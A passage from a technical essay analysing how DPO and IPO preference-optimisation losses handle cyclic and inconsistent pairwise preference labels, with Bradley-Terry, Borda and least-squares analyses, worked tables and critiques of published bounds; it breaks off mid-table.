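A Bradley-Terry fit can also disagree with the majority when there is no cycle. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) shows that random utility models, the family that includes Bradley-Terry, don't always follow the majority opinion. The example from Xing in which every majority favours the better response is a case of this. The Bradley-Terry fit puts B above A, although A beats B 60% of the time, because B wins more often overall. If annotators compare every pair equally often, B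 wins an average of 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28 of its two comparisons, and A wins 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20. B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow defeat by A. Kemeny's rule would instead return A, B, C, given enough labels for the observed majorities to match the true ones.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* formalizes this requirement as pairwise majority consistency. If some order agrees with every majority, a rule must return that order. Bradley-Terry violates the requirement on Xing's data. On the cycle with a repeated label, no order agrees with all three majorities, so the requirement does not determine which order DPO should learn.

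### From the gaps to the policy's probabilities

At the minimum, the implicit reward gaps don't depend on β, but the policy's probabilities do. If the gap between two responses is u, the ratio of their probabilities is e^(u/β) times the ratio under the reference model. At β = 1, the ratio of A to B is 2.3 times its reference value. At β = 0.1, it is about 4,400 times its reference value, and the ratios of A to C and of C to B are each about 66 times theirs.

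The earlier reference policy gives A a probability of 2% and B and C 1% each. If their total stays at 4%, the policy trained with β = 0.1 gives A 3.97%, C 0.03% and B 0.0005%. A gets almost all the probability within the triple, although the fitted model gives it only a 70% chance of beating B and a 60% chance of beating C.

The implicit rewards are in the order A, C, B, but the policy's probabilities may be in a different order. Chen and colleagues stress this distinction because a language model generates responses according to its probabilities, not its implicit rewards. If the reference made B 10,000 times as probable as A, the trained policy would still make B about 2.3 times as probable, despite the 4,400-fold shift towards A. The reference can give A a much lower probability simply because A is longer, since longer responses usually have lower total probabilities.

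### Repeating the label many times

Now let the data contain N copies of A≻B and still only one label each for B≻C and C≻A. The same steps lead to

N·x³ + (N − 1)·x² − 1 = 0,

where the gap between A and B is u_AB = −2 log x. For every N above 1, the positive root is less than 1, so u_AB is positive and the other two gaps are negative. More copies of A≻B never bring the policy into agreement with either of the other labels.

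| Copies of A≻B | u_AB | u_BC and u_CA | Fitted probability of A≻B | Fitted probability of B≻C and of C≻A | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.839 | −0.420 | 69.8% | 39.7% | 0.642 |
| 5 | 1.798 | −0.899 | 85.8% | 28.9% | 0.464 |
| 10 | 2.476 | −1.238 | 92.2% | 22.5% | 0.316 |
| 100 | 4.688 | −2.344 | 99.1% | 8.8% | 0.057 |

The mean loss falls towards zero, mainly because copies of an easy label make up more and more of the data. Over the same range, the loss on each of the other two labels rises from 0.693 to 2.435 as the policy becomes more confident in its two errors. Judged by the mean alone, the fit would appear to improve steadily.

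The gap between A and B grows like the logarithm of N. Rearranging the cubic gives

u_AB = log N + log[(1 + x)/(1 + x²)].

When x is between 0 and 1, the last term is never negative and its maximum is about 0.19, so the gap is between log N and about log N + 0.19.

With N labels for A≻B, one for B≻A, and no third response, the fitted gap between A and B is exactly log N. In the cycle, the chain B≻C, C≻A therefore limits that gap almost as tightly as a single direct label for B≻A would, even though no annotator preferred B to A.

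Because the implicit reward gap between A and B grows logarithmically with N, the ratio of their probabilities, relative to the reference, grows roughly as N^(1/β). With ten copies and β = 0.1, this ratio rises by a factor of about 57 billion. The ratio of A to C rises by a factor of about 240,000, although C is preferred in the only comparison between the two.

### When a finite minimum exists

The gaps remain finite however large N is, because only the directions of the comparisons determine whether they are finite. Each label can be drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser. DPO has a minimiser with finite implicit reward gaps if and only if the resulting graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can follow the arrows from every response to every other. This assumes that the policy can set the scores of the compared responses freely.

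The result goes back to Zermelo (1929), *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, which studied how to estimate chess players' strengths from tournament results. Glickman, who dates the paper to 1928, explains that Zermelo split tournaments into groups of players for whom the estimation problem has a proper solution, and analysed what happens to strengths across groups. Ford rediscovered part of this in 1957, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's work, and stated the condition simply: however the players are divided into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the theorem for the logarithms of the strengths, which correspond to DPO's implicit rewards.

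Hunter's explanation of why the condition is necessary applies directly here. Suppose one group of responses wins every comparison with the rest. Doubling the strength of every response in that group doesn't change the probabilities of results within either group, but it makes every observed result between the groups more probable. Each further doubling lowers the loss again, so the loss has no minimum.

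To see why strong connection is sufficient, suppose that the highest and lowest scores differ by R. With n responses, some chain of at most n − 1 arrows leads from the lowest response to the highest, so the score must rise by at least R/(n − 1) along one of them. At that step, the recorded winner scores at least that much lower than the loser, so the loss on the label is at least R/(n − 1). The loss therefore grows without limit as R does. Because f is strictly convex, the minimum is also unique, apart from a constant added to every score.

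The argument also gives a rough upper limit on R. With M labels, the total loss at the reference is M·log 2, and the loss at the minimiser is no higher, so R is at most (n − 1)·M·log 2. For the four labels in the example, this limit is 5.5, while the true range is 0.839.

With one label for each pair, three responses satisfy the condition only if the labels form a cycle. In the ranking A≻B, B≻C, A≻C, no arrow leads back to A, so the gaps grow without limit. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch and colleagues prove that the gaps also grow without limit for datasets in which each response appears in only one pair, with a definite winner. They argue that such datasets are close to ordinary practice, because most preference datasets have only one or a few labels for each pair of responses. The parameter β can slow the growth of the gaps but not stop it.

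A cycle stops the reward gaps from growing without bound because it provides a path back from every loser to every winner. Direct disagreement about a pair has the same effect because, as Hollender and Kraiczy point out, the loss then contains a term for each direction, and the two terms together penalise a large gap.

Parts of a dataset may be strongly connected even if the whole isn't. Butler and Whelan show how to divide the items into groups within which every fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Between two groups, the fitted probability is 1 if the arrows lead only one way, and the data leave it undetermined if they lead neither way. For example, if a fourth response beat A, B and C, its implicit reward would rise above theirs without limit, but the gaps among A, B and C would still converge to 0.839, −0.420 and −0.420.

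## Win probabilities that no scalar reward fits

When several annotators judge each pair, the data give win probabilities instead of single winners. In Condorcet's paradox, three annotators rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. DPO learns no preference from these labels, even though each annotator is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example with three equal groups of a population instead of three annotators.

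The expected loss on a pair with win probability p and gap u is

p·f(u) + (1 − p)·f(−u) = f(u) + (1 − p)·u.

In a symmetric cycle, where p is the same at every step, the terms (1 − p)·u add up to zero because the gaps u add up to zero. This leaves the loss of the hard-label cycle, which reaches its minimum of log 2 (0.693 nats) when all gaps are zero. The best policy therefore keeps the reference ratios for any p, but the share of the minimum loss that comes from noise changes with p.

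### Noise and inconsistency in a symmetric cycle

Write q = σ(u) for the probability that the policy's gap implies. The expected loss is the cross-entropy between p and q, and it splits into two parts:

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

The first part is the entropy, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It doesn't depend on the policy, so it is the noise floor. The second is the KL divergence between the true and the fitted probability, D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero only when q = p. The inconsistency loss is the minimum, over all scalar rewards, of this divergence averaged over pairs. In a symmetric cycle the best q is 1/2, so the inconsistency loss is log 2 − H(p).

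| Probability that each response beats the next | Noise floor | Inconsistency loss | Inconsistency as a share of the best loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.020 | 3% |
| 66.7% | 0.637 | 0.057 | 8% |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.193 | 28% |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.368 | 53% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.693 | 100% |

A training curve would show the same loss, 0.693, for every row. For the three annotators, 92% of that loss comes from ordinary disagreement, which no model could remove, even one that took both responses as input and predicted the win probability directly.

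The inconsistency loss also measures how quickly repeated votes would reveal the cycle. On average, each label adds this amount to the log-likelihood advantage of the true probabilities over the best scalar reward. With win probabilities of 2/3, the evidence favors the true probabilities by 20 to 1 after about 53 labels, or 18 on each pair. This takes about 150 labels at 60% and about 8 at 90%.

Disagreement among annotators with consistent rankings can't produce the lower rows of the table. Any ranking of three responses agrees with at most two of A≻B, B≻C and C≻A, so the three probabilities add up to at most 2 across any population of such annotators. A symmetric three-response cycle with win probabilities above 2/3 therefore requires some annotators whose own preferences are cyclic.

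Longer cycles can produce a larger inconsistency loss. Suppose ten annotators rank ten responses, each starting at a different point of the same circular order. Every response then beats the next with probability 9/10. If the dataset compares only neighbours on the circle, the inconsistency loss is 0.368, as in the table. If it compares all pairs equally often, equal scores are still the best fit, but many pairs have win probabilities closer to 1/2, and the inconsistency loss falls to 0.147, about a fifth of the total loss.

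The way developers record votes can change how the loss divides between noise and inconsistency without changing the policy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that many prominent alignment projects reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before training. On the three annotators' data, this turns each win probability of 2/3 into 1. The best loss is still log 2 and the policy stays at the reference, but the noise floor falls to zero, so the share of the loss due to inconsistency rises from 8% to 100%. Measuring that share on the majority labels would greatly overstate how cyclic the annotators' preferences are.

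### Separating the part that a reward can fit

Most cyclic data aren't symmetric, and the best reward then fits part of the pattern. To find which part, treat the log odds on all compared pairs as one list of numbers and look for the scores r whose differences come closest to it, by minimising

Σ ρ_ij·(ℓ_ij − (r_i − r_j))²,

where ρ_ij is the share of comparisons between i and j. The fitted differences are the potential part of the log odds. What remains is the cyclic part.

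Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced this split to ranking problems. Their method gives a ranking together with a "certificate of reliability", which is the size of the cyclic part. A large cyclic part means the data have no good overall ranking. They note that the calculation is an ordinary least-squares regression, whereas Kemeny's rule is computationally intractable for large sets.

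For three responses with equal weights, the cyclic part of each step is the average of the log odds around the loop. Subtracting it from each step leaves three remainders that sum to zero, so some set of scores fits them exactly. In the 2/3 cycle, every step has the same log odds, so the remainders are all zero.

On larger graphs, the cyclic part's values over each response's comparisons, weighted by ρ, still add up to zero. Jiang and colleagues divide the cyclic part into one component that circulates around triangles of responses and another that circulates around longer loops but sums to zero around every triangle. If the ten annotators above compared only neighbours, the dataset would contain no triangles, so a search for inconsistent triples would find nothing.

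Xing proves that this least-squares fit is approximately the Bradley-Terry fit when the log odds are small (Proposition 2). The Bradley-Terry fit makes each response's expected wins equal its observed wins. Near zero, σ(t) is close to 1/2 + t/4, so matching the win probabilities at each response amounts to matching the log odds, which is the condition for a least-squares minimum. The error shrinks with the cube of the log odds. With enough data and a policy that can take any form, DPO's implicit reward therefore approaches the potential part, and the cyclic part does not affect it.

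Proposition 7 in the same work estimates the inconsistency loss at about one eighth of the mean squared cyclic part. The factor of one eighth is half the second derivative of the KL divergence at even odds, as in the quadratic term of a Taylor series. With respect to the fitted log odds, that derivative is q(1 − q), which equals 1/4 at even odds. Since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, the estimate is also an upper bound for log odds of any size, which Dong and colleagues prove as part of their Theorem B.1.

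In a symmetric cycle the cyclic part is the full log odds on every step, which makes the estimate easy to test.

| Probability at each step | Log odds | One-eighth estimate | Exact inconsistency loss | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.405 | 0.0206 | 0.0201 | 2% |
| 66.7% | 0.693 | 0.0601 | 0.0566 | 6% |
| 80% | 1.386 | 0.240 | 0.193 | 25% |
| 90% | 2.197 | 0.603 | 0.368 | 64% |

The estimate is therefore good enough for most purposes when cycles are moderate, and on votes between language models Xing found it about 12% too high. It fails for strong preferences, because at win probabilities above 91.3% it exceeds log 2, and therefore the whole loss, and at 100% it is infinite.

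The estimate also shows that a majority cycle may add very little to the loss. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, where A beats B 51% of the time, B beats C 51% and C beats A 54%, while D beats A 53% of the time, B 52% and C 51%. If every pair counts equally, the least-squares scores are 0.06 for D, 0.02 for C, −0.02 for B and −0.06 for A. These scores match D's three comparisons, and the cyclic part is 0.08 on each step from A to B to C and back to A. The inconsistency loss is about 0.0004 nats, less than a tenth of one percent of the total.

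The main result of Liu and colleagues is that if at least three annotators' rankings of n responses are drawn at random, the probability that some of the responses form a majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. They prove this for uniformly random rankings and for a family of models in which some responses are moderately more popular than others. They conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences. That follows, but the theorem concerns only whether a cycle exists. It sets no minimum size for the cyclic part of the preferences, so we can't use it to estimate how much worse a scalar reward predicts the labels.

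### A consistent majority order that the fit reverses

Liu and colleagues count a reward as capturing the preferences if, in every pair of responses, it gives a higher score to the one the majority prefers. A reward like this exists whenever the majority preferences contain no cycle. DPO may still not learn such a reward, because it fits the win probabilities and not just which response wins.

In Xing's example, where the majorities give the order A, B, C, the log odds around the loop are ε, 5ε and −ε. The cyclic part is a third of their sum, or 5ε/3, on each step. Subtracting it leaves

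- A over B: ε − 5ε/3 = −2ε/3
- B over C: 5ε − 5ε/3 = 10ε/3
- C over A: −ε − 5ε/3 = −8ε/3

With C's reward set to zero, the fitted rewards are 8ε/3 for A and 10ε/3 for B. The cyclic part was larger than A's lead over B, so removing it puts B ahead.

At ε = 0.4 the approximation is already rough, but the order is the same. Solving the exact conditions gives rewards of 0.984 for A, 1.107 for B and 0 for C.

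| Pair | True win probability | Fitted win probability |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 59.9% | 46.9% |
| A beats C | 59.9% | 72.8% |
| B beats C | 88.1% | 75.2% |

The inconsistency loss is 0.042 nats, about 7% of the total, compared with an estimate of 0.056. It is roughly a hundred times the loss in the four-response example, even though only the four-response example contains a majority cycle. It is smaller than the 2/3 cycle's loss of 0.057, although the cycle sums are almost the same (2.00 here and 2.08 for the 2/3 cycle). This is because the KL divergence is less sensitive to errors in log odds when a probability is as far from one half as B's 88%.

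The order of A and B has little effect on the loss. A policy that scored them equally could reach an inconsistency loss of 0.0425, less than 0.001 nats above the 0.0416 for the reversed order. The effect on the policy can be larger. With the fitted gap of 0.12 and β = 0.1, DPO raises the probability of B relative to A by a factor of 3.4. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that optimisation can magnify an aggregation error that looks minor in the reward.

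They also prove that if the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution, the best reward ranks responses exactly by Borda score, whatever the size of the log odds. A response's Borda score is the probability that annotators prefer it to another draw from that distribution, with a draw of the same response counted as a tie. At the minimum of the loss, expected and observed wins match, so the Borda score of y equals the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over draws z. This average is the same strictly increasing function of r(y) for every response, so the reward and the Borda score put responses in the same order.

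*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a version of this result for "hidden context", meaning influences on the labels that the model can't observe, such as the annotator's identity. The three annotators with rotated rankings are one such case, and pooling their labels gives all three responses the same Borda score.

In Xing's example with equal sampling, the rule implies that B overtakes A if B's win rate against C exceeds A's by more than 2p_AB − 1. At ε = 0.4, A beats B 59.9% of the time, so the required gap is 20 percentage points, and the actual gap is 28. The reversal disappears once ε exceeds about 0.63. At ε = 1, for example, the required gap is 46 points, but the actual gap is only 26.

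The theorem also explains the result on the dataset in which A≻B appeared twice. Its comparison counts of 2, 1 and 1 match the proportions expected if A and B are each drawn 40% of the time and C 20%. The Borda scores are then 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, which gives the order A, C, B that DPO learned.

### How sampling changes the learned order

Borda scores depend on the opponents, so the choice of pairs affects the ranking even when every win probability stays fixed. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by describing DPO's minimiser as the implicit reward whose win probabilities minimise the KL divergence from the true ones, with each pair weighted by its number of labels. The paper assumes that the policy class is too limited to represent the true scalar reward, and shows that DPO can then reverse preferences. The formula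 also applies when no scalar reward fits, because the entropy it leaves out doesn't depend on the policy. In Xing's example, however, a more flexible policy wouldn't help.

If responses are drawn independently, A ranks above B whenever C makes up less than about 26% of the draws. With one copy of each response, C's share is a third, so B comes first. Adding a paraphrase that annotators treat exactly like the original can change this order, even though their preferences among A, B and C stay the same. A paraphrase of either A or B lowers C's share to a quarter and moves A narrowly ahead of B, so B can lose first place because a copy of B was added. A paraphrase of C increases B's lead.

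Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-duplicates especially relevant for language models, which tend to generate many wordings of a few underlying answers. The number of wordings depends on the sampling process as much as on human preferences.

Reducing the votes to majority verdicts would restore the order A, B, C. Halpern and colleagues show that this method is equivalent to Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none. But the three verdicts then form a hard-label ranking, so DPO would widen the gap between the implicit rewards of A and B without limit, even though A received only 60% of the votes against B.

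### Whether the reversal is a mistake

In Xing's account, each pair's log odds equal the true reward difference times an attention multiplier. A's true advantage over C is twice as large as B's, but its multiplier is only a tenth as large (ε/2 against 5ε). DPO therefore treats A's advantage over C as small, because annotators mostly miss it.

The example's win probabilities, after rounding, could also come from a very different population, in which no annotator has overlooked anything. Suppose 48% of annotators rank the responses ABC, 12% rank them ACB and 40% rank them BCA. A then beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% and B beats C 88%. Sixty percent put A first and 40% put it last, while 88% put B first or second. B is a reasonable compromise here, and the Borda rule is designed to rank such a response first. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over the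 support of a narrower majority. They also give the classic objection that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

No number of pairwise labels can show which description is right. Xing proves that if annotators may also have a default tendency on each pair, such as a preference for the format of one response, then any rewards can fit any win probabilities (Proposition 3). Showing which description is right would take other evidence, such as complete rankings from individual annotators, which would reveal the 40% who put A last.

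### Lower bounds from cycle sums

The one-eighth estimate limits the inconsistency loss from above. Dong and colleagues bound it from below. Draw three responses independently, let C be their cycle sum, and let κ be the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the three pairs. Their Theorem 4.2 states that the inconsistency loss is at least

(1/18) × the average of κ·C².

On the 2/3 cycle, three independent draws from the responses A, B and C are all different with probability 2/9. When they are, κ = 2/9 and C² = (3 log 2)² = 4.32. Otherwise, C = 0. The bound is therefore 0.012. The true value under the same sampling is 0.038, which is two thirds of 0.057, because a third of the pairs are the same response twice and contribute zero.

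Most of the slack comes from repeated draws. Given two different responses, a third draw completes the triangle only one time in three, which loses a factor of 3. The rest of the proof loses just 6%. For a single triangle whose three pairs count equally, the same steps without the repeats give a tighter pair of limits:

κ·C²/18 ≤ inconsistency loss ≤ C²/72.

For the 2/3 cycle, these limits are 0.053 and 0.060, and the true value is 0.057. For the 90% cycle, the limits are much further apart, at 0.217 and 0.603, and the true value is 0.368.

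The lower limit in Theorem 4.2 applies only to rewards whose fitted probability on each pair is no further from one half than the true probability. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild because any reward that matches the true log odds satisfies it. But when cycle sums are nonzero, no reward matches all the log odds, and the best fit may violate the condition. In Xing's example, the fit violates it by giving A a 72.8% chance against C, when the true probability is 59.9%.

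The lower limit of 0.023 happens to hold there, but the formula can give a limit that is too high. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 99.3% of the time, the log odds are all 5 and so is the cycle sum. The formula then gives a lower limit of 0.0092, but the best scalar reward has an inconsistency loss of 0.0072. That reward makes A almost certain to beat C, which violates the condition. Under Dong and colleagues' sampling, repeated draws add enough slack that the limit fails only when the probabilities are far more extreme.

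### The bound for DPO

Dong and colleagues extend their result to DPO in Theorem C.1, which states that the loss above the noise floor is at least

8e + (ℓ²/2)·P.

If the policy's internal features are the same for two responses, it must give them the same implicit reward. In the first term, e is the mean squared difference between the true win probabilities and their averages over responses with the same features. In the second term, P is the probability that three independently drawn responses form a majority cycle in which every step has a win probability of at least 1/2 + δ, with each cycle weighted by its κ, and ℓ is the log odds corresponding to 1/2 + δ.

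The constant 8 is an error. The proof for reward models uses Pinsker's inequality, D(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)², at this step, and the corresponding bound for reward models has a 2. An example from the same work shows that 8 is too large. In the 2/3 cycle with identical features for A and C, every win probability is 1/2 when averaged over the responses that the features can't tell apart, so P is zero and e is (2/3) × (1/6)² = 0.0185. Under the theorem, the loss must then be at least 0.148 above the noise floor, but the reference policy's loss is only 0.038 above it. With a constant of 2, the lower bound is 0.037, which is correct and nearly exact.

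The proof for the second term has a gap. Theorem C.1 drops the condition on the fitted probabilities but still uses the quadratic bound that relied on it, D(p‖σ(t)) ≥ (p(1 − p)/2)·(t − t_p)², where t_p is the log odds of p. The bound fails at p = 1/2, where the left side is log cosh(t/2) and the right side is t²/8, because the left side is smaller for every t other than zero. At t = 4, for example, the left side is 1.33 and the right side is 2.

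The term itself survives, because a majority cycle limits how far the best gaps can go. Consider one such triple with equal weights and the three gaps that minimise its loss:

1. Since the gaps must sum to zero, the best fit lowers all three win probabilities by the same amount.
2. If one gap is negative, another must be positive. The pair with the positive gap has a true probability p_j and a fitted one above 1/2, so the common reduction is less than p_j − 1/2.
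3. The pair with the negative gap started above 1/2, so its fitted probability is still above 1 − p_j.
4. Every fitted probability therefore lies between 1 − p_max and p_max, where p_max is the largest true probability in the cycle. In that range the curvature of the KL divergence is at least κ, and the quadratic bound holds with κ in place of p(1 − p).

No other policy can have a lower loss on that triple, so averaging over triples gives the second term with its original constant. The corrected bound, 2e + (ℓ²/2)·P, holds without a limit on the implicit rewards. On the 2/3 cycle with features that distinguish all three responses, the bound is 0.012, the same as in Theorem 4.2. On Xing's example with such features, it is zero because the majorities form no cycle. DPO's best fit to that example still has an inconsistency loss and ranks B above A.

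## The same triples under IPO's squared loss

IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. On cyclic triples, it learns the same order as DPO, although some researchers credit it with handling non-transitive preferences because its objective doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. Like DPO, it leaves the policy at the reference when the cycle is symmetric. The two methods differ in how far they move the policy, and IPO's loss can stay above zero even when the labels form a perfect ranking.

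### From the objective to the loss

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define the objective directly in terms of win probabilities. The policy's responses y compete with responses y′ drawn from a fixed distribution μ, and training maximises

E[probability that y beats y′] − τ·KL(π‖π_ref).

The coefficient τ weights the penalty for leaving the reference policy, as β does in RLHF. Azar and colleagues consider a family of objectives that replace the win probability p with some increasing function of p. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, choosing the log odds gives the same optimal policy as DPO. But the log odds become infinite as p approaches 1, and then no finite τ can keep the policy close to the reference. IPO uses p itself, which never exceeds 1.

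Write w(y) for the Borda score from the previous section, the average probability that y beats a draw from μ. The first term of the objective is the average of w(y) over the policy's responses, so the problem has the same form as RLHF with w as the reward, and the same kind of solution:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(w(y)/τ).

If P is the table of win probabilities, w is the matrix product Pμ. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* writes the exponent as βPμ, with β = 1/τ. A larger β there means a weaker pull towards the reference, the opposite of its meaning in DPO.

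To train on recorded labels, let h be the winner's log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), minus the loser's. This is DPO's implicit reward gap u divided by β. The IPO loss on a label is

(h − c)², where c = 1/(2τ).

The factor of 2 arises because the derivation uses each label twice, once with the winner listed first and once with it listed second. Azar and colleagues start from a target of 1/τ when the first response in a pair wins and 0 when it loses, so the two orderings give (h − 1/τ)² and h². Their average is (h − c)² + c², where c = 1/(2τ), and the constant c² has no effect on training.

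Chen and colleagues point out that this target is a fixed margin over the reference policy's log-ratio. In the earlier example, the reference makes B 10,000 times as probable as A, so a label A≻B can reverse their order only if c exceeds 9.2, which requires τ below 0.054.

To prove that this loss leads to π*, Azar and colleagues first write a loss whose target for each pair is [w(y) − w(y′)]/τ. These targets are differences of average win rates, so they sum to zero around every loop. The policy π* meets all of them and has zero loss, but it doesn't reproduce cyclic preferences. Azar and colleagues then prove that using the labels as targets instead changes the loss only by a constant, provided that y and y′ are independent draws from μ. The constant contains the label noise and the cyclic part of the preferences, which the averages leave out.

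### Whether IPO can model non-transitive preferences

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) says the objective "allows modeling non-transitive preferences". The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls IPO "preference model free". Both descriptions are fair. Every response has an average win rate whether or not the preferences are cyclic, so the objective always has an optimum. Even on cyclic data, that optimum wins against μ at least as often as any other policy at the same KL divergence from the reference.

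IPO's solution is more limited. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes IPO as the RLHF objective with a particular scalar reward, the expected win rate w against the reference policy. Hu and colleagues express the optimal log-ratio gap between two responses as the difference between two such rewards, divided by the KL coefficient. Azar and colleagues note that ordinary RLHF could optimise their objective with w as the reward. Because w gives each response one number, it is a potential, and its differences sum to zero around every cycle.

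A table of win probabilities for n responses has n(n − 1)/2 free numbers, and the IPO policy depends on them only through n − 1 differences in average win rate. If μ is uniform, all three responses have an average win rate of 1/2 in the cycle where each beats the next with probability 2/3, in the reverse cycle, and when every win probability is 1/2. IPO returns the reference policy in all three cases.

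IPO therefore models non-transitive preferences only in the sense that its objective remains well defined without transitivity. The trained policy still can't represent a cycle. DPO also remains well defined on most cyclic data. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum is the RLHF policy for the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward, even when the preferences don't follow that model, as long as a finite best fit exists. IPO's advantage is that its optimum maximises the regularised win rate, which doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model being right.

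Paulus and colleagues also note that this optimum is only the best response to one fixed opponent, μ, whereas a Nash equilibrium is robust against any opponent. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) studies an online version of IPO, which compares the policy's own responses. Repeated training of this kind can behave differently on cycles.

### Why IPO and DPO learn the same order

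When the two responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, DPO's implicit reward is a strictly increasing function of the Borda score, as the previous section showed. IPO's log-ratio is the Borda score divided by τ, plus a constant. The two methods therefore order the log-ratios the same way for any win probabilities, cyclic or not.

With equal sampling, IPO therefore ranks B above A in Xing's example, as DPO does, even though a majority prefers A. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that no fixed μ can prevent such reversals for every table of win probabilities. But if one response beats every other by majority, μ can always be chosen for that table so that IPO ranks that response first. In Xing's example, this requires μ to give C a probability below about 26%, the same threshold as for DPO.

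The same work also proves that IPO preserves the majority order under every μ if preferences are strongly transitive. Strong transitivity means that when A ranks above B and B above C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Xing's example doesn't meet this condition because A beats C less often than B does.

Azar and colleagues report an experiment that seems to contradict the shared order. Three of its four responses form a cycle: y₁ beats y₂ 99% of the time, y₂ beats y₃ 75% and y₃ beats y₁ 75%. The fourth, y₄, beats each of the others 75% of the time. According to the paper, at τ = 0.1 IPO ranks y₄ first, while DPO ranks y₁ first because of its 99% win rate against y₂.

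These win probabilities don't support that difference. With equal sampling, the average win rates are 0.69 for y₄, 0.50 for y₁, 0.44 for y₃ and 0.38 for y₂. The reference policy is uniform, so both methods should rank y₄ first at convergence. Changing μ can't make their rankings differ either, because both would rank the responses by the new averages.

With a coefficient of 0.1, IPO makes y₄ 6.7 times as probable as y₁, whereas DPO makes it about 5,000 times as probable. This is consistent with the experiment's other conclusion, that IPO keeps the policy closer to the reference.

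### Cycles with one definite winner in each pair

For the labels A≻B, B≻C and C≻A, the three gaps sum to zero, so the terms −2ch in the squared losses cancel. What remains is

mean loss = c² + mean of h².

The loss reaches its minimum, c², when all gaps are zero. Training starts at this minimum, so the policy stays at the reference for every τ, as it does under DPO. The cycle again acts only as a regulariser, but the quadratic formula is exact here, whereas for DPO it holds only for small gaps. If other data move one of the three responses, IPO's pull back towards the reference keeps growing in proportion to the gap.

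*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* describes IPO as a special case of fitting the policy to a known reward, in which the winner has reward 1 and the loser 0. In this cycle, each response wins once and loses once, so its reward would be 1 in one pair and 0 in the other. Minimizing the squared loss gives all three the same score.

Azar and colleagues mention this cycle but trained only on the ranking A≻B, B≻C, A≻C. Their DPO policy put all its probability on A for every τ, while the IPO policy stayed near the reference policy when τ was large.

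The IPO paper also describes an experiment on the shortest cycle, A≻B and B≻A, with a third response C that appears in no comparison. It reports that DPO ignores the reference policy at every τ, while IPO lowers C's probability gradually. The dataset as printed can't produce this result, because neither loss depends on C's score. That behaviour would require at least one comparison that C loses.

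If A≻B appears twice and B≻C and C≻A once each, IPO minimises

[2(h_AB − c)² + (h_BC − c)² + (h_CA − c)²] / 4

with the three gaps summing to zero. At the minimum, the weighted errors must be equal, so 2(h_AB − c) = h_BC − c = h_CA − c. The solution is

h_AB = 0.4c, h_BC = h_CA = −0.2c.

The order is A, C, B, as under DPO. The mean loss is [2 × 0.36 + 2 × 1.44]c²/4 = 0.9c², so 90% of the initial loss remains, compared with about 93% for DPO.

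With N copies of A≻B, the gap between A and B is c(2N − 2)/(2N + 1), and each of the other two gaps is −1/2 times that. The table compares the effect on the policy when τ = 0.1 for IPO (so c = 5) and β = 0.1 for DPO.

| Copies of A≻B | IPO's gap h_AB | Share of IPO's initial loss remaining | Change in A-to-B ratio, IPO | Change in A-to-B ratio, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | none | none |
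| 2 | 0.40c | 90% | × 7.4 | × 4,400 |
| 10 | 0.86c | 36% | × 73 | × 57 billion |
| 100 | 0.99c | 4% | × 138 | × 2.3 × 10²⁰ |

IPO's gap approaches c as N grows, so the ratio of A to B can't rise by more than a factor of e⁵, or about 148. DPO's ratio has no upper limit. This difference holds for any choice of τ and β, although the two coefficients aren't strictly comparable because DPO's rewards are in log odds and IPO's are probabilities.

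### Noise and inconsistency in the squared loss

When A beats B with probability p, the expected loss on the pair is

p(h − c)² + (1 − p)(h + c)² = [h − (2p − 1)c]² + 4p(1 − p)c².

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so it is the noise floor. The target for the gap is now (2p − 1)c, where 2p − 1 is A's win margin, its probability of winning minus its probability of losing. IPO therefore fits scores to win margins by least squares. Jiang, Lim and colleagues introduced this calculation for rankings, and here it applies to margins instead of log odds. It is exact for IPO, while for DPO it is an approximation that works when log odds are small.

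In a symmetric cycle, all the gaps are zero at the minimum and the total loss is c² for any p. At p = 2/3, the noise floor is 8/9 of the total and the inconsistency loss is the remaining 1/9.

| Probability that each response beats the next | IPO noise floor | IPO inconsistency loss | Inconsistency as a share of DPO's loss |
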